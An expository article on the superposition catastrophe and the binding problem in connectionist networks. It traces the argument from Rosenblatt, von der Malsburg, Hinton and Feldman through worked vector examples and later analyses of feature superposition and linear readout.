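# The superposition catastrophe and the binding problem in connectionist theory

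## Local codes, distributed codes and adding patterns together

The superposition catastrophe is a problem that arises when a neural network represents several things at once over the same units, each as a pattern of activity across many of them. The patterns add together, and the sum may not show which parts came from which thing. If such a network is shown a red square and a green circle, its activity may represent red, green, square and circle without representing that the square is the red one. This is one form of the binding problem, the question of how a system represents which features belong to the same object, or which participant fills which role in an event, such as who chased whom.

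Theorists pressed the argument in the 1980s, during the revival of connectionism, which tried to explain perception, memory and language with networks of simple connected units rather than programs that manipulate symbols. The standard text of that revival was Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). The problem is still relevant. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) points out that many current networks also appear to represent their input as a sum of overlapping patterns, and such a sum has no order or structure of its own.

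### Units and the activity vector

A unit is a simple processor, loosely modelled on a nerve cell, with a numerical activity level that can change over time. It receives signals from other units over connections, each with a weight that is positive if the signal excites the unit and negative if it inhibits it. The unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and sets its own activity from the total. In some models, activity can be any real number. In others it lies between 0 and 1, and in many it can only be 0 (off) or 1 (on).

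The activity vector lists the activity levels of all the units in a layer (a group of units working side by side) at one moment. If a layer has four units and only the first and third are on, its activity vector is (1, 0, 1, 0). The weights store what the network has learned, but they change too slowly to hold what it currently represents, so that has to be in the activity vector. Two things present at the same time must therefore share one activity vector.

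### One unit per item, or a pattern per item

The simplest way to use such a layer is to give each item its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of the same book. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. Here are both for four items over four units.

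| Item | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Green square | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Green circle | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

In the local code, the first unit stands only for red squares. In the distributed code, the four units stand for red, green, square and circle, in that order, so each item uses two units and shares each of them with one other item.

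This distributed code is unusually easy to read because each unit still has a meaning of its own. In many distributed codes, the units do not. For example, four on/off units have sixteen possible patterns, which a designer could assign to sixteen coloured shapes in any order. A single active unit would then mean very little unless one knew the state of the other three. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note built on coloured-shape examples by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, argues that people have used "distributed" for two different strategies. One builds items out of shared features, as in the table, so that what the network learns about one item can carry over to others. The other packs many unrelated items into few units, which saves units but makes most colours and shapes impossible to pick out by simple means.

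The definition requires both that each item be spread over many units and that items share units. A code that gave each item its own private block of ten units would meet only the first requirement. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that sharing is what makes a code distributed in any interesting sense, as LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a textbook section, recounts. Spreading an item over many units protects it against the loss of any one of them. Sharing units produces both generalization and the trouble with adding patterns together.

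An earlier version of the idea came from neuropsychology. In *The Organization of Behavior*, Hebb (1949) proposed that frequently repeated stimulation slowly builds a "cell-assembly", a diffuse group of brain cells that can act together briefly as a closed system. In Hebb's theory, no single nerve cell is essential to any habit or perception.

### Reading a pattern out

A pattern is only useful if other parts of the network can act on it. The simplest way is a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the activities in a layer. With activity vector v and weights w, the readout is

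w · v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

A single unit computes the same readout, a weighted sum of its inputs, before it sets its own activity. In his chapter on linear algebra for Rumelhart and McClelland, Michael Jordan explains geometrically that, among input vectors of equal length, the readout is largest for the one that points most nearly in the direction of the weights. The weights therefore act as a template. If the weights on the distributed code are set to the red square's pattern, (1, 0, 1, 0), the readout is 2 for a red square, 1 for a red circle, 1 for a green square and 0 for a green circle. A unit that fires only above 1.5 is then a red-square detector, as long as the layer holds one item at a time.

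With the local code, a readout can pick out any set of items. To respond to red squares and green circles but not to the other two, it can use the weights (1, 0, 0, 1) and fire above one half. With the distributed code in the table, no weights and threshold can produce this response. Suppose some did. The weights for red and square would add up to more than the threshold, and so would those for green and circle, so all four weights would add up to more than twice the threshold. But the weights for red and circle would add up to at most the threshold, and so would those for green and square, so the same four weights would add up to at most twice the threshold, which is a contradiction. Hinton and colleagues treat this limitation as another aspect of the binding problem, and it arises even with only one object present.

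### Adding two patterns

Now put two items in front of the network together. Each unit in the layer sums whatever arrives. If the red square alone would send it a certain input, and the red circle alone another, the two at once send it the total. In a layer whose units simply take on the level of their input, the activities therefore add:

(1, 0, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 1, 1).

If the units can only be on or off, each unit is on whenever either pattern uses it, and the result is (1, 0, 1, 1). This loses the 2, which was the evidence that there were two red things. Units that can count do better, but not by much. For broadly tuned units that each cover a region of space, Hinton and colleagues say that counting lets the code tolerate a few items close together, "but not many".

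Linear readouts behave very simply when activities add. The readout of a sum is the sum of the readouts:

w · (x + y) = w · x + w · y.

The red-square template gives 2 for the red square and 1 for the red circle, and for the two together it gives exactly 3. A linear readout gets each item's separate contribution and nothing further about the pair. (With on/off units the rule fails; the template gives 2 for the combined pattern, the same as for a red square alone.)

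How much this matters depends on the code. In the local code, red square plus red circle is (1, 1, 0, 0), which shows exactly which items are present, as does the sum of any other set of the four items. In the distributed code, only some sums identify their items. The sum for a red square and a green circle, for example, doesn't show which colour goes with which shape. Some models still add patterns on purpose. Vector symbolic architectures, a family of models that represent symbols as long, random patterns, store a set of symbols as the sum of their patterns and identify its members by comparing the sum with each symbol's own pattern. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) analyses how accurate that retrieval is, and notes that the summing loses information in every model of the family.

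The superposition catastrophe is named after superposition in the older sense, in which the patterns of several items are active at once over the same units and add together. In interpretability research, which tries to work out what the activity inside trained networks represents, superposition now means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, as directions that cannot all be at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) provided the standard small-scale demonstrations of this. A layer can store features this way even if only one is ever active at a time. The distributed code in the table does not, because it has four features on four units.

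### Why connectionists wanted distributed codes

The local code copes well with several items, but researchers who gave it up did so mainly because distributed codes generalize better. Suppose a network learns to respond to a red square by raising the weight from every active unit by 0.5. In the distributed code the weights become (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). The response to a red square is now 1. The response to a red circle or a green square has also risen to 0.5, even though the network was never trained on either. The response to a green circle is still 0. In the local code the same training changes one weight and affects only red squares.

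Hinton and colleagues illustrate generalization with apes. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns over the same units, a network generalizes in the same way without extra machinery, because changing the effects of one pattern changes the effects of similar patterns. Later learning can correct the generalization. If all apes share one part of their pattern and differ in the rest, learning that chimpanzees like onions strengthens connections from both parts. Learning that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions then weakens the connections from the shared part, so the liking becomes attached to the part specific to chimpanzees.

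Local codes can also support generalization. A designer can link the chimpanzee unit to the gorilla unit and let activity spread between them, so that knowledge attached to one has some effect when the other is active. Hinton and colleagues concede that such a system is hard to distinguish clearly from a distributed one, since activating a concept turns on many units in both. But the local scheme needs the extra links and the spreading process to generalize, whereas in the distributed scheme generalization follows from the patterns themselves.

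The other great attraction of distributed codes was that they need no spare unit for a new concept. In a local code, each new concept needs its own unit, which must already have suitable connections if learning can only adjust existing ones. Hinton and colleagues calculate the odds of finding one in a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others. A given unit has a one in a hundred chance of connecting to any particular other unit, so its chance of connecting to six particular units is one in a million million. The chance that any of the million units will do is therefore one in a million. In a distributed code, learning makes many small changes to the network's weights until a new pattern becomes stable. This can happen gradually, with one concept splitting into two variants over many occasions. Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is choosing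 a good pattern for the new concept.

They also trained a small network to see how such a code behaves under damage. It had 30 units for the letters of a word, 20 units in the middle and 30 units for features of meaning, and it learned 20 three-letter words with randomly chosen meanings. Each middle unit took part in many words. After long training, the network produced the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing any one middle unit usually raised the error rate slightly for several words rather than wiping out one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing there were 140 errors, and 83 of those were exactly the meaning of some other word. The result is good evidence that losing a unit has small effects spread over several words, but it doesn't show that a distributed code needs fewer units, since a local code would also have needed 20 middle units for 20 words.

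Overlap between patterns makes generalization possible, but Hinton and colleagues observe that the same effect is called interference when the task is to remember unrelated facts exactly. Orthogonal patterns would not interfere with one another, but they would not generalize either. Holding two items at once is harder still. They assume that the brain is divided into modules, so a mental image and a sentence would occupy different ones, and only items of the same kind would compete for the same units. But within a module, different items are alternative patterns over the same units. If chimpanzee and onion are two such patterns, it is hard to represent both at the same time, and the fact that chimpanzees like onions requires both.

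## The argument for the superposition catastrophe

### Two figures on one retina

The difficulty of holding two items on one set of units was known before the connectionism of the 1980s. Rosenblatt (1961), the psychologist who invented the perceptron, worked through an example in *Principles of Neurodynamics*. A perceptron is an early kind of trainable network with sensory units that form a simple retina, association units that each respond to a set of points on it, and response units that give the output. In the basic design, training adjusts the connections from the association units to the response units.

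Suppose a perceptron has learned to respond with (1, 0) to one pattern and (0, 1) to another, and then receives both at once. Each response unit gets a positive signal from one pattern and a roughly equal negative signal from the other. These signals nearly cancel, so a network without feedback could just as well produce any of the four on/off responses.

Rosenblatt then gave the network two properties to describe, shape and position. Four response units stand for triangle, square, top and bottom, in that order. After training on single figures, a triangle in the top half of the retina should produce (1, 0, 1, 0) and a square in the bottom half (0, 1, 0, 1). The network is then tested on two scenes, one with a triangle above a square and the other with a square above a triangle. If it switched on every response that was true of something in the scene, it would give (1, 1, 1, 1) for both,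 even though the activity on the retina differs between them.

To address this, Rosenblatt added feedback connections from the response units to the association units, half of them excitatory and half inhibitory. If the triangle unit happens to come on first in the scene with the triangle on top, the feedback changes which association units are active. The new set overlaps heavily with the set that was active during training on top triangles, because three of the four response units are already in the state they had then. Their connections therefore turn on the "top" unit, and the output settles at (1, 0, 1, 0). If the square unit had come on first, the output would have settled at "square, bottom". In both cases, the network describes one object consistently and ignores the other.

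In a variant, a control mechanism adjusts the thresholds of the association units to keep their total activity constant. The association units then end up in almost the state they would have if the chosen object were alone. Rosenblatt predicted this by reasoning about how the sets of active units overlap. Chance factors such as momentary noise decide which object the network selects, although in a version with a second, auditory input, a spoken word such as "square" could influence the choice.

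This solution works only for objects that the network has already learned one at a time. In a later chapter, on "figural unity", or seeing a group of parts as one thing, Rosenblatt pointed out that people can see even a totally unfamiliar arrangement as an object. He listed five kinds of cue that help them, roughly from strongest to weakest: relative motion, depth, surface properties such as colour and texture, contours, and familiarity. The feedback mechanism used only familiarity, and it needed scenes without overlap or clutter. Rosenblatt sketched a network that would separate patterns by their motion, but still called the general problem "one of the most severe challenges to all theories of brain mechanisms".

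In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) distinguish segregation, which is finding the objects in a scene, from representation, which is keeping them apart afterwards. They place the superposition catastrophe under representation. A network could find the triangle and the square without error and still lose their arrangement when it turned both into activity on the same four units.

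Greff and colleagues credit Rosenblatt with first pointing out a simple form of the problem in neural networks. They trace the debate in neuroscience to the psychologist Peter Milner, in *A Model for Visual Shape Recognition* (1974), and to Christoph von der Malsburg. Milner asked how the brain recognises one shape when several are in view, and suggested that the cells responding to one figure might fire together, out of step with those responding to another.

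### Von der Malsburg's diagnosis

Von der Malsburg (1981), in the technical report *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, made the problem an objection to brain theory in general. On the conventional view, each cell stands for some feature and is active when that feature is present. A mental state is then the set of cells active at that moment, which is close to Hebb's cell assembly. Von der Malsburg traced the difficulties of this view to a single deficiency, that it has no way to express relations between active cells, such as the fact that two of them represent parts of the same object. There is therefore no basis for dividing an active assembly into subassemblies.

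One of the report's examples is seeing two people in the street, both in jackets and trousers. The cells for all their clothes are active together, and nothing in that set shows which jacket goes with which trousers. The report compares such a code to summarizing a paragraph by its letter counts alone. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same letter counts. The comparison is a little harsh, because a cell that stands for a jacket is more informative than a letter, but counting whole words would not separate those two sentences either.

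Position can show which upper and lower garments belong to the same person only if some cells respond to a garment at a particular place. If separate cells represent place and garment, place is one more feature that must be paired. In Rosenblatt's two scenes, position was one of the properties that the output failed to pair correctly.

The 1981 report doesn't use the phrase "superposition catastrophe". Greff and colleagues attribute it to von der Malsburg's "Am I Thinking Assemblies?" (1986), which appeared in *Brain Theory*, Palm and Aertsen's (1986) proceedings of an October 1984 meeting in Trieste. The name fits because two assemblies that become active together merge into one larger assembly. To solve this, von der Malsburg proposed using the fine timing of the cells' signals to mark which of them belong together.

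Von der Malsburg did not think the later success of neural networks had settled the matter. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism* (2023), he still finds no satisfactory answer to how mental patterns correspond to physical states of the brain. He attributes this to a deadlock between a tradition inspired by neuroscience and another inspired by digital computing, and uses Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 attack on connectionism to illustrate the deadlock.

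### Two dots and two sets of units

Hinton and colleagues met the same difficulty in a more practical setting, while trying to represent the position of a dot on a plane accurately with few units. One scheme uses an X group, in which each unit covers an interval of horizontal position, and a Y group, in which each unit covers an interval of vertical position. A dot switches on one unit in each group, and accuracy rises in proportion to the number of units.

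The scheme fails with two dots. Dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) activate four units, and dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) activate the same four. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem, because the representation "does not specify what goes with what". They contrast it with an ordinary computer program, which would store each dot's two coordinates side by side in one record, so that their position in memory shows which coordinates belong together. The X and Y groups have no equivalent of a record.

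The same chapter proposes avoiding the clash between chimpanzee and onion by giving each role its own module, so that the pattern for chimpanzees goes on the agent module and the pattern for onions on the patient module. Each module can still use a distributed code, since only the role has fixed units. Separate modules bind items to roles within a single fact, but they do not keep two facts apart. If the network must represent at the same time that gorillas like leaves, the agent module has to hold chimpanzee plus gorilla and the patient module onion plus leaves, which is also what they would hold if chimpanzees liked leaves and gorillas liked onions.

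A footnote in the chapter gives a harder case, in which the second item is not already in view and the network must produce it while still holding the first. If someone asks the system for John's father, it must represent John to find the answer. But if John and his father are alternative patterns on the same units, the system can hardly represent the father without losing John.

### Feldman's case against diffuse codes

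Some connectionists took these problems as a reason to limit how many units represent each concept. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986), Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, compared a purely local "punctate" code with a "holographic" code, in which every unit in the system takes part in every concept. He rejected both extremes but argued that the truth lay close to the punctate end, with between three and a hundred units for each concept.

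Feldman argues against a single cell per concept by counting the units it would require. The visual system registers at least six properties at each point: orientation, intensity, hue, depth, direction of motion and size. With ten values for each property, there are a million combinations. A unit for every combination at each of about a million points would take a trillion units, ten times the 100 billion neurons Feldman assumes the brain has. Combinations therefore have to share units.

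The paper describes an efficient way to share them, called coarse-fine coding. Each unit is sharply tuned for one property and loosely tuned for the others. If a loosely tuned unit responds to five of a property's ten values, two loose steps cover the property. The six properties need six sets of 10 × 2⁵ units, one set for each sharply tuned property. That makes 1,920 units at each point instead of 1,000,000.

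When such a code covers only size and orientation, a stimulus activates one unit sharply tuned for its size and another sharply tuned for its orientation, and together they specify both properties. But if two stimuli fall within each other's loose ranges, the four active units overlap at four points. Two of these are the real stimuli. The other two, which Feldman calls ghosts, combine the size of one stimulus with the orientation of the other, and they are exactly as active as the real ones.

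Feldman also shows a ghost causing a wrong answer in a network that looks up products in a multiplication table. Suppose the network codes numbers by range and by whether they are odd or even, so that the code for 2 is "below 3" and "even". If 1 and 4 are active at the same time, the 1 switches on "below 3" and the 4 switches on "even", which completes the code for 2 although 2 was not entered. The network may then give 8, the product of 2 and 4. Separate receiving sites for the first and second numbers would prevent this particular error, but Feldman takes it as a sign of how delicate it is to compute with distributed codes.

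At the holographic extreme, each concept is a pattern over the whole memory. The argument against it is that when a person thinks of their grandmother at the White House, the patterns for the two concepts overlap and the result is garbled. Using fewer active units per concept would make such errors rarer. Drawing on an analysis by David Willshaw, Feldman reports that, if the overlaps are random, a memory is reliable only when the number of active units per pattern grows as the logarithm of the total number of units. For a million units, this is about twenty, so a reliable diffuse memory is fairly compact.

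Feldman calls both the ghosts and the garbling "cross-talk", but they are different failures. Sparser patterns make garbling rarer. They do not prevent ghosts, because a ghost perfectly matches the pattern for something that is not there.

The paper's other objections concern communication between concepts. If one concept uses 100 units and must connect to 50 others, connecting every unit directly to every target takes 5,000 links. Routing them through one intermediate unit takes only 150, but that unit is then a compact code for the concept. Diffuse patterns would also have to travel between parts of the brain one at a time to avoid mixing. Feldman thought this would be far too slow, because people respond in a few hundred milliseconds on a wide range of tasks, which leaves time for only about a hundred successive steps of neural firing.

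Feldman rejected Rosenblatt's proposed solution, attention, for the same reason. The paper's example is a cowboy film in which each frame contains a posse, a horse, a rider, a saddle and a hat. Attention could pass these on one by one in a sensible order only if the system had already worked out the structure of the scene. This is a good objection to a system that must pass on every object in every frame, but it is weaker against Rosenblatt's network, which only had to report one object and could ignore the rest.

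Feldman's appeal to human errors is weaker. Feldman argues that if people's codes suffered from cross-talk, someone who saw a horse and a chair might report apple sauce, or a rocking horse if the code were built from small features. But Feldman cites no experiment on whether people make the rocking-horse kind of error.

### The four premises

These texts differ in vocabulary and in what they want to explain, but together they contain an argument with four premises.

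1. Items share units.
2. Only which units are active carries meaning.
3. A layer holds several items by adding their patterns.
4. The pattern for a compound, such as a red square, is the sum of the patterns for its features.

The example of the red square and the blue circle shows how they work together. Let four units stand for red, blue, square and circle, in that order. By the fourth premise, the red square is (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 1, 0), and the blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1). The third premise says that the layer adds them when both are present:

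(1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1).

Now swap the colours, so that the scene contains a red circle and a blue square:

(1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1, 1).

The two scenes produce identical activity vectors. Because the items share units, a unit's position in the vector cannot show which object a feature came from. Because only activity counts, no other property of the units can show it either, so the network is in the same state for both scenes. Rosenblatt's response code would give the same vectors, with red and blue replacing triangle and square, and square and circle replacing top and bottom.

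The result doesn't depend on each feature having a unit to itself. Write r, b, s and c for the patterns of red, blue, square and circle over any number of units. Then

(r + s) + (b + c) = (r + c) + (b + s),

simply because the order of addition makes no difference. For instance, over three units, let red be (2, 1, 0), blue (0, 1, 2), square (1, 0, 1) and circle (1, 1, 0). The red square is (3, 1, 1) and the blue circle (1, 2, 2), which add up to (4, 3, 3). The red circle is (3, 2, 0) and the blue square (1, 1, 3), which also add up to (4, 3, 3). A thousand units would do no better. Nor does it help that these units have graded levels of activity, so the second premise could equally have been that only the activity vector carries meaning.

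Later layers cannot recover the lost information. Both scenes produce (4, 3, 3), so any computation on that vector gives the same result for both, regardless of the number of layers or the amount of training. A network that has learned that squares are usually red might label the square red, but it would do the same when the square was blue.

The argument applies only when two objects differ in both colour and shape. A red square and a red circle add up to r + s + r + c, and exchanging their colours gives the same scene. The smallest ambiguous case therefore needs two objects, two colours and two shapes.

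### How firm each premise is

The best supported premise is that items share units, since Feldman's count of a million million units makes some sharing unavoidable. The premise would be false if each object had its own block of units. With units 1 to 4 for one object and 5 to 8 for the other, the red square and blue circle become (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1), which differs from (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0) for the red circle and blue square. But the number of blocks limits how many objects the network can hold, and what it learns about red squares in one block does not carry over to the other unless the two have matching weights. Separate blocks therefore lose some of the generalization that made sharing attractive.

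A common reading of nerve signals supported the second premise. Feldman reprints the physiologist Horace Barlow's 1972 "neuron doctrine", which holds that a cell's firing rate expresses how certain it is that the cell's feature is present. On this reading, firing rate can't also show which features go together. Hinton and colleagues added another restriction. They warned theorists against letting a unit's activity have unlimited precision, because a single unit could then carry an infinite amount of information. This rules out encoding the pairings in the distant decimal places of a unit's activity, but not in the times at which units fire. The connectionist texts mostly leave timing out of the model, and nothing in them shows that it carries no meaning.

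The third premise, that activity patterns add, holds in a layer whose units take on the level of their input. Feedback can change that, as it does in Rosenblatt's network. Its association units begin with activity from both objects, but once one response takes hold, excitation and inhibition from the response units leave them in a state close to the one a single object would produce. Addition therefore occurs only in certain networks at certain moments, and a network can avoid it by processing fewer things at once.

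The argument depends most on the premise that a compound is the sum of its features, which is also the easiest premise to overlook. Suppose a designer keeps the other three premises and the four patterns from the example, but assigns (1, 0, 1, 0) to the red square, (1, 0, 0, 1) to the blue circle, (0, 1, 1, 0) to the red circle and (0, 1, 0, 1) to the blue square. The red square and blue circle now add up to (2, 0, 1, 1), and the red circle and blue square to (0, 2, 1, 1). The items still share units and the layer still adds their patterns, but these two scenes no longer collide. Two other scenes do, because a red square with a blue square and a red circle with a blue circle both give (1, 1, 1, 1). Adding a few units and choosing patterns so that no two pairs have the same sum would remove that collision too.

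This also qualifies von der Malsburg's claim that an active assembly offers no basis for dividing it. If a network has already learned the assemblies, and their patterns do not all come from a common stock of features, it can sometimes work out from the sum which ones are active. The claim holds in full for combinations that the network has never met. A network that has seen only purple circles and green triangles has no stored pattern for a purple triangle, so it has to build one, and the obvious way is to add the patterns for purple and triangle. People see such things easily, as Rosenblatt stressed with unfamiliar figures. The fourth premise is thus a drawback that comes with a benefit connectionists wanted, the ability to carry knowledge of familiar features over to new combinations. Greff and colleagues quote a similar conclusion from the psychologists John Hummel and Keith Holyoak,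 who in 1993 described an "inherent tradeoff" between distributed representations and systematic binding.

The argument needs all four premises, so a remedy only has to give up one. Most later proposals do so fairly cleanly. In the table below, Rosenblatt's feedback network falls under attention, and the modules for agent and patient fall under separate units.

| Remedy | What happens to the red square and the blue circle | Premise it gives up |
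|---|---|---|
| Separate units for each object or role | Each object's features go on a different block of units | 1. Items share units |
| Temporal synchrony | The units for red and square fire at the same moments, and the units for blue and circle at other moments | 2. Only which units are active carries meaning |
| Attention to one object at a time | The layer holds the red square first and the blue circle afterwards | 3. A layer holds several items by adding their patterns |
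| Conjunctive coding | Some units respond to red squares but not to everything red or everything square | 4. A compound's pattern is the sum of its features' patterns |
| Role-filler binding | The network multiplies the pattern for red by the pattern for square, does the same for blue and circle, and only then adds | 4. A compound's pattern is the sum of its features' patterns |

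## Lost pairings and crosstalk: two kinds of ambiguity

Feldman called both ghosts and garbled patterns "cross-talk". Later writers have used "superposition catastrophe" just as loosely. They all mean that adding patterns together makes a network's state ambiguous, but they differ on what becomes ambiguous.

For Greff and colleagues, the superposition catastrophe is an ambiguity about which feature belongs to which object. In their example, a colour-and-shape code is in the same state for a red apple and a green pear as for a green apple and a red pear. *How Lateral Connections and Spiking Dynamics May Separate Multiple Objects Moving Together*, a study of simulated vision, uses the term for the same problem, false conjunctions between features of different stimuli. This ambiguity is a lost pairing, in which two arrangements of the same features give exactly the same sum.

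Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, apply the term "superposition catastrophe" to short-term memory for several words at once. In their version, a blend of distributed patterns is ambiguous because nobody can recover the original patterns from it, so it is unclear which items are present at all. This is crosstalk, an error in reading out one item caused by other active items with overlapping patterns. The same group's earlier paper, *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), says that activating such patterns together "often" gives an ambiguous blend. "Often" is accurate for crosstalk, which depends on the particular patterns, but a code that builds objects by adding features always loses the pairings.

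Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, explain the catastrophe with an example that works only if units are either on or off. Suppose three units stand for a, b and c. Activating the pairs ab and bc turns on all three units, and so does activating the pair ac and b alone. If activities add instead, the first case gives (1, 2, 1) and the second gives (1, 1, 1), so the two can be distinguished, but adding activities doesn't help with a lost pairing.

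### Counting the lost pairings

Suppose a scene contains k objects, each with its own colour and its own shape. If each object's pattern is a colour vector plus a shape vector, the sum for the scene is

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) + (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ),

where the r's are the colour vectors and the s's the shape vectors. As with two objects, the sum is the same whichever colour goes with which shape. The first colour could belong to any of k shapes, the second to any of the remaining k − 1, and so on, so the number of possible pairings is k! (k factorial, or k × (k − 1) × … × 1).

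We can also measure the loss in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If all k! pairings are equally likely, the sum loses log₂(k!) bits.

| Objects | Possible pairings | Information lost (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 120 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 15.3 |

The loss per object also grows, from half a bit with two objects to almost two bits with eight. A third property increases the loss. If four objects also have four different sizes, there are 24 ways to assign the sizes for each of the 24 ways to assign the colours, giving 576 arrangements, or 9.2 bits.

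The loss is smaller when objects share a feature. If a scene contains a square, a circle and a triangle, and two are red and one is green, only three arrangements are possible, one for each shape that could be green. The loss is also smaller when some pairings are more common than others. If the square is red and the circle blue in 90 per cent of two-object scenes, and the colours are swapped in the rest, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits.

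### Thirty-six objects in eleven dimensions

The same loss appears in the geometry of the code. Six colours and six shapes make 36 possible objects. If each object's pattern is a colour vector plus a shape vector, the 36 patterns span at most eleven dimensions, even in a layer large enough to give each object its own independent direction.

Suppose there are six colours and six shapes, and each object's pattern is the sum of a colour pattern and a shape pattern. Starting from the red square's pattern, we can build any other object's pattern by adding the change from red to its colour and the change from square to its shape. There are five possible colour changes and five possible shape changes, so the red square's pattern and these ten changes are enough to build all 36 patterns. With m colours and n shapes, the patterns span at most m + n − 1 dimensions. Trager, Perera and colleagues prove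 in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) that each further property with n values adds at most n − 1 dimensions. A thousand objects built from three properties with ten values each therefore span at most 28 dimensions.

Trager and colleagues also give a test for whether a set of patterns has this additive form. The difference between two patterns must not depend on anything the two objects have in common. For example, red square minus red circle must equal blue square minus blue circle. Moving two terms across the equals sign gives

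red square + blue circle = red circle + blue square,

which is the lost pairing itself. So if a layer adds its objects' patterns, every swap of this kind collides when the code is additive, and only then. The fourth premise of the argument, that a compound is the sum of its features, is therefore necessary for a total loss of pairings as well as sufficient.

The 25 missing dimensions correspond to 25 (five times five) independent equations of this form. A code can regain those dimensions if each pattern also contains a part specific to its combination of properties. According to *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024), if every combination can have such a part, the number of dimensions generally rises from the sum of the properties' contributions to their product. Under Trager and colleagues' way of counting, the 36 objects then span 36 dimensions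 instead of 11.

### When different sets of items have the same sum

Crosstalk can occur even between items that share no features such as colour or shape. Suppose three unrelated items have the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). Superimposing A and B gives (1, 1), which is also the pattern for C alone. A network in this state could be representing both A and B or only C.

Two different sets of items collide when their patterns have the same sum. Any item in both sets adds the same amount to each, so the sets collide exactly when their remaining patterns have equal sums. A code therefore confuses some sets of items exactly when one can choose some of its patterns, give each a plus or minus sign, and get a total of zero, as here with A + B − C = 0.

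Lost pairings meet the same condition, because red square + blue circle − red circle − blue square = 0. This equation follows from how the code builds its patterns, so it holds whatever vectors stand for the features, whereas the one for A, B and C is an accident of the patterns chosen. Changing C to (1, 2) gives all seven possible sets of one or more of the three items different sums, without any extra units.

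Patterns are linearly independent if the only way to multiply each by a number and get a sum of zero is to multiply them all by zero. This rules out the plus-and-minus combinations, so independent patterns never collide. Independence is a stronger requirement than needed, though. With C = (1, 2), the patterns are not independent, because C = A + 2B, yet the sums still differ. In an extreme case, a single unit with activity 1, 2, 4 and 8 for four items gives a different total for each of the sixteen possible sets. But that unit must have sixteen distinguishable levels, and for twenty items it would need more than a million. This is the unlimited precision that Hinton and colleagues warned against. Codes without independence also fail if items can be active at different strengths, since A plus B at double strength is the same as C.

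Independent patterns are more robust because a weighted sum can read each item out of the mixture. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose patterns overlap. Suppose cat is (1, 0) and happy is (1, 1). If the readout for cat uses cat's own pattern as its weights, it gives 1 for cat and also 1 for happy, which is crosstalk. With the weights (1, −1), it gives 1 for cat and 0 for happy, however strong happy is. The weights (0, 1) do the same for happy. In general, each independent pattern has a part that no combination of the others can produce, and weights that pick out only that part ignore the other patterns.

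This kind of readout is sensitive to noise when patterns are nearly parallel. If happy were (1, 0.1), almost parallel to cat, the readout for cat would need the weights (1, −10), and any random variation in the second unit would be multiplied by ten. The method also has a hard limit, because a layer of d units can have at most d linearly independent patterns.

### Few active items out of many

A layer can exceed that limit if only a few of its items are ever active together. Suppose at most k items are active at a time, at any strengths, and two different mixtures have the same sum. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k patterns that equals zero. This can't happen if every group of 2k patterns is linearly independent, so the sum then identifies the mixture even when there are far more items than units.

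Any two of the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1) are linearly independent, so the condition holds for k = 1. If only one item is active, the vector (3, 3) must be C at strength 3. If two can be active, it might also be A and B, each at strength 3.

Random patterns with graded activities almost always satisfy the condition once there are 2k units, so in principle twenty units could identify any ten active items out of a million. But finding those items might mean trying an enormous number of combinations, and the slightest noise could spoil the result. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, shows how to find them efficiently with somewhat more units. A standard method chooses the mixture with the smallest total strength among all those that could have produced the observed vector. Garg and colleagues restate the classical result that this can recover the mixture exactly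 with a number of units proportional to k log(m/k), which grows only logarithmically with m, the number of possible items.

That method is not a weighted sum, and Garg and colleagues prove that if every item must be readable by a weighted sum, the number of units needed grows nearly as the square of k. Each of the k active items adds a small error to the readout for any other item, so to keep the total error small, each contribution must shrink in proportion to k. The overlap between random patterns falls only with the square root of the number of units, so shrinking it by a factor of k takes k² times as many units. Garg and colleagues show that no choice of patterns and weights avoids most of this increase, and that adding a threshold after the weighted sum does not help much. With a million items and ten active, and leaving out the constant factors, the two formulas give about 115 units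 for the best decoder and about 1,400 for weighted sums.

Storing a list of which items are active and how strongly would avoid overlaps altogether. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out that such a list is very compact, since its length depends only on k, the number of active items, but that a small error in an index makes it refer to a completely different item. If the items are stored as a sum instead, a small error changes each readout only slightly.

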